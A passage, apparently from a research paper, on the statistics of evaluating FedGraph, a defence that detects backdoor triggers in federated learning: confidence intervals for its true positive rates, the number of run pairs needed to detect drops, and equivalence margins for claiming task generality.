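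FedGraph's results on uneven data show how much the uncertainty depends on what is counted as an independent observation. With an α of 0.1, its true positive rates for the five triggers were 97.5%, 100%, 91.25%, 56.25% and 81.25%, an average of 85.25%. The interval around that average is about 81% to 88% if all 400 decisions are treated as independent, but about 63% to 100% if only the five runs are. The wider interval is only a rough guide, because the runs used different triggers and so it reflects differences between attacks as well as chance. Even so, the narrower interval is clearly far too narrow.

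In the same data, the change in FedGraph's true positive rate between IID data and an α of 0.1 varied across the five triggers with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If changes between domains vary as much, a larger study would need about 34 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 10 points, or about ten pairs for a drop of 20 points. Each pair should use the same items, division and malicious clients in both domains, so that these don't add to the variation.

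A study can fail to find a drop without showing that there is none. The researchers should decide in advance how large a change they would accept, for example 10 points in the true positive rate and 1 point in the false positive rate. The margin for false positives has to be much tighter because most clients in a real system are honest. The researchers could claim task generality only if the whole confidence interval for each change lies within its margin. With 34 pairs and the same standard deviation, the interval for the true positive rate would extend about 7 points either side of the observed change, so a defence could pass if that change was below 3 points. With five pairs, the interval would extend about 25 points either side, and even a defence that worked equally well in both domains couldn't pass.
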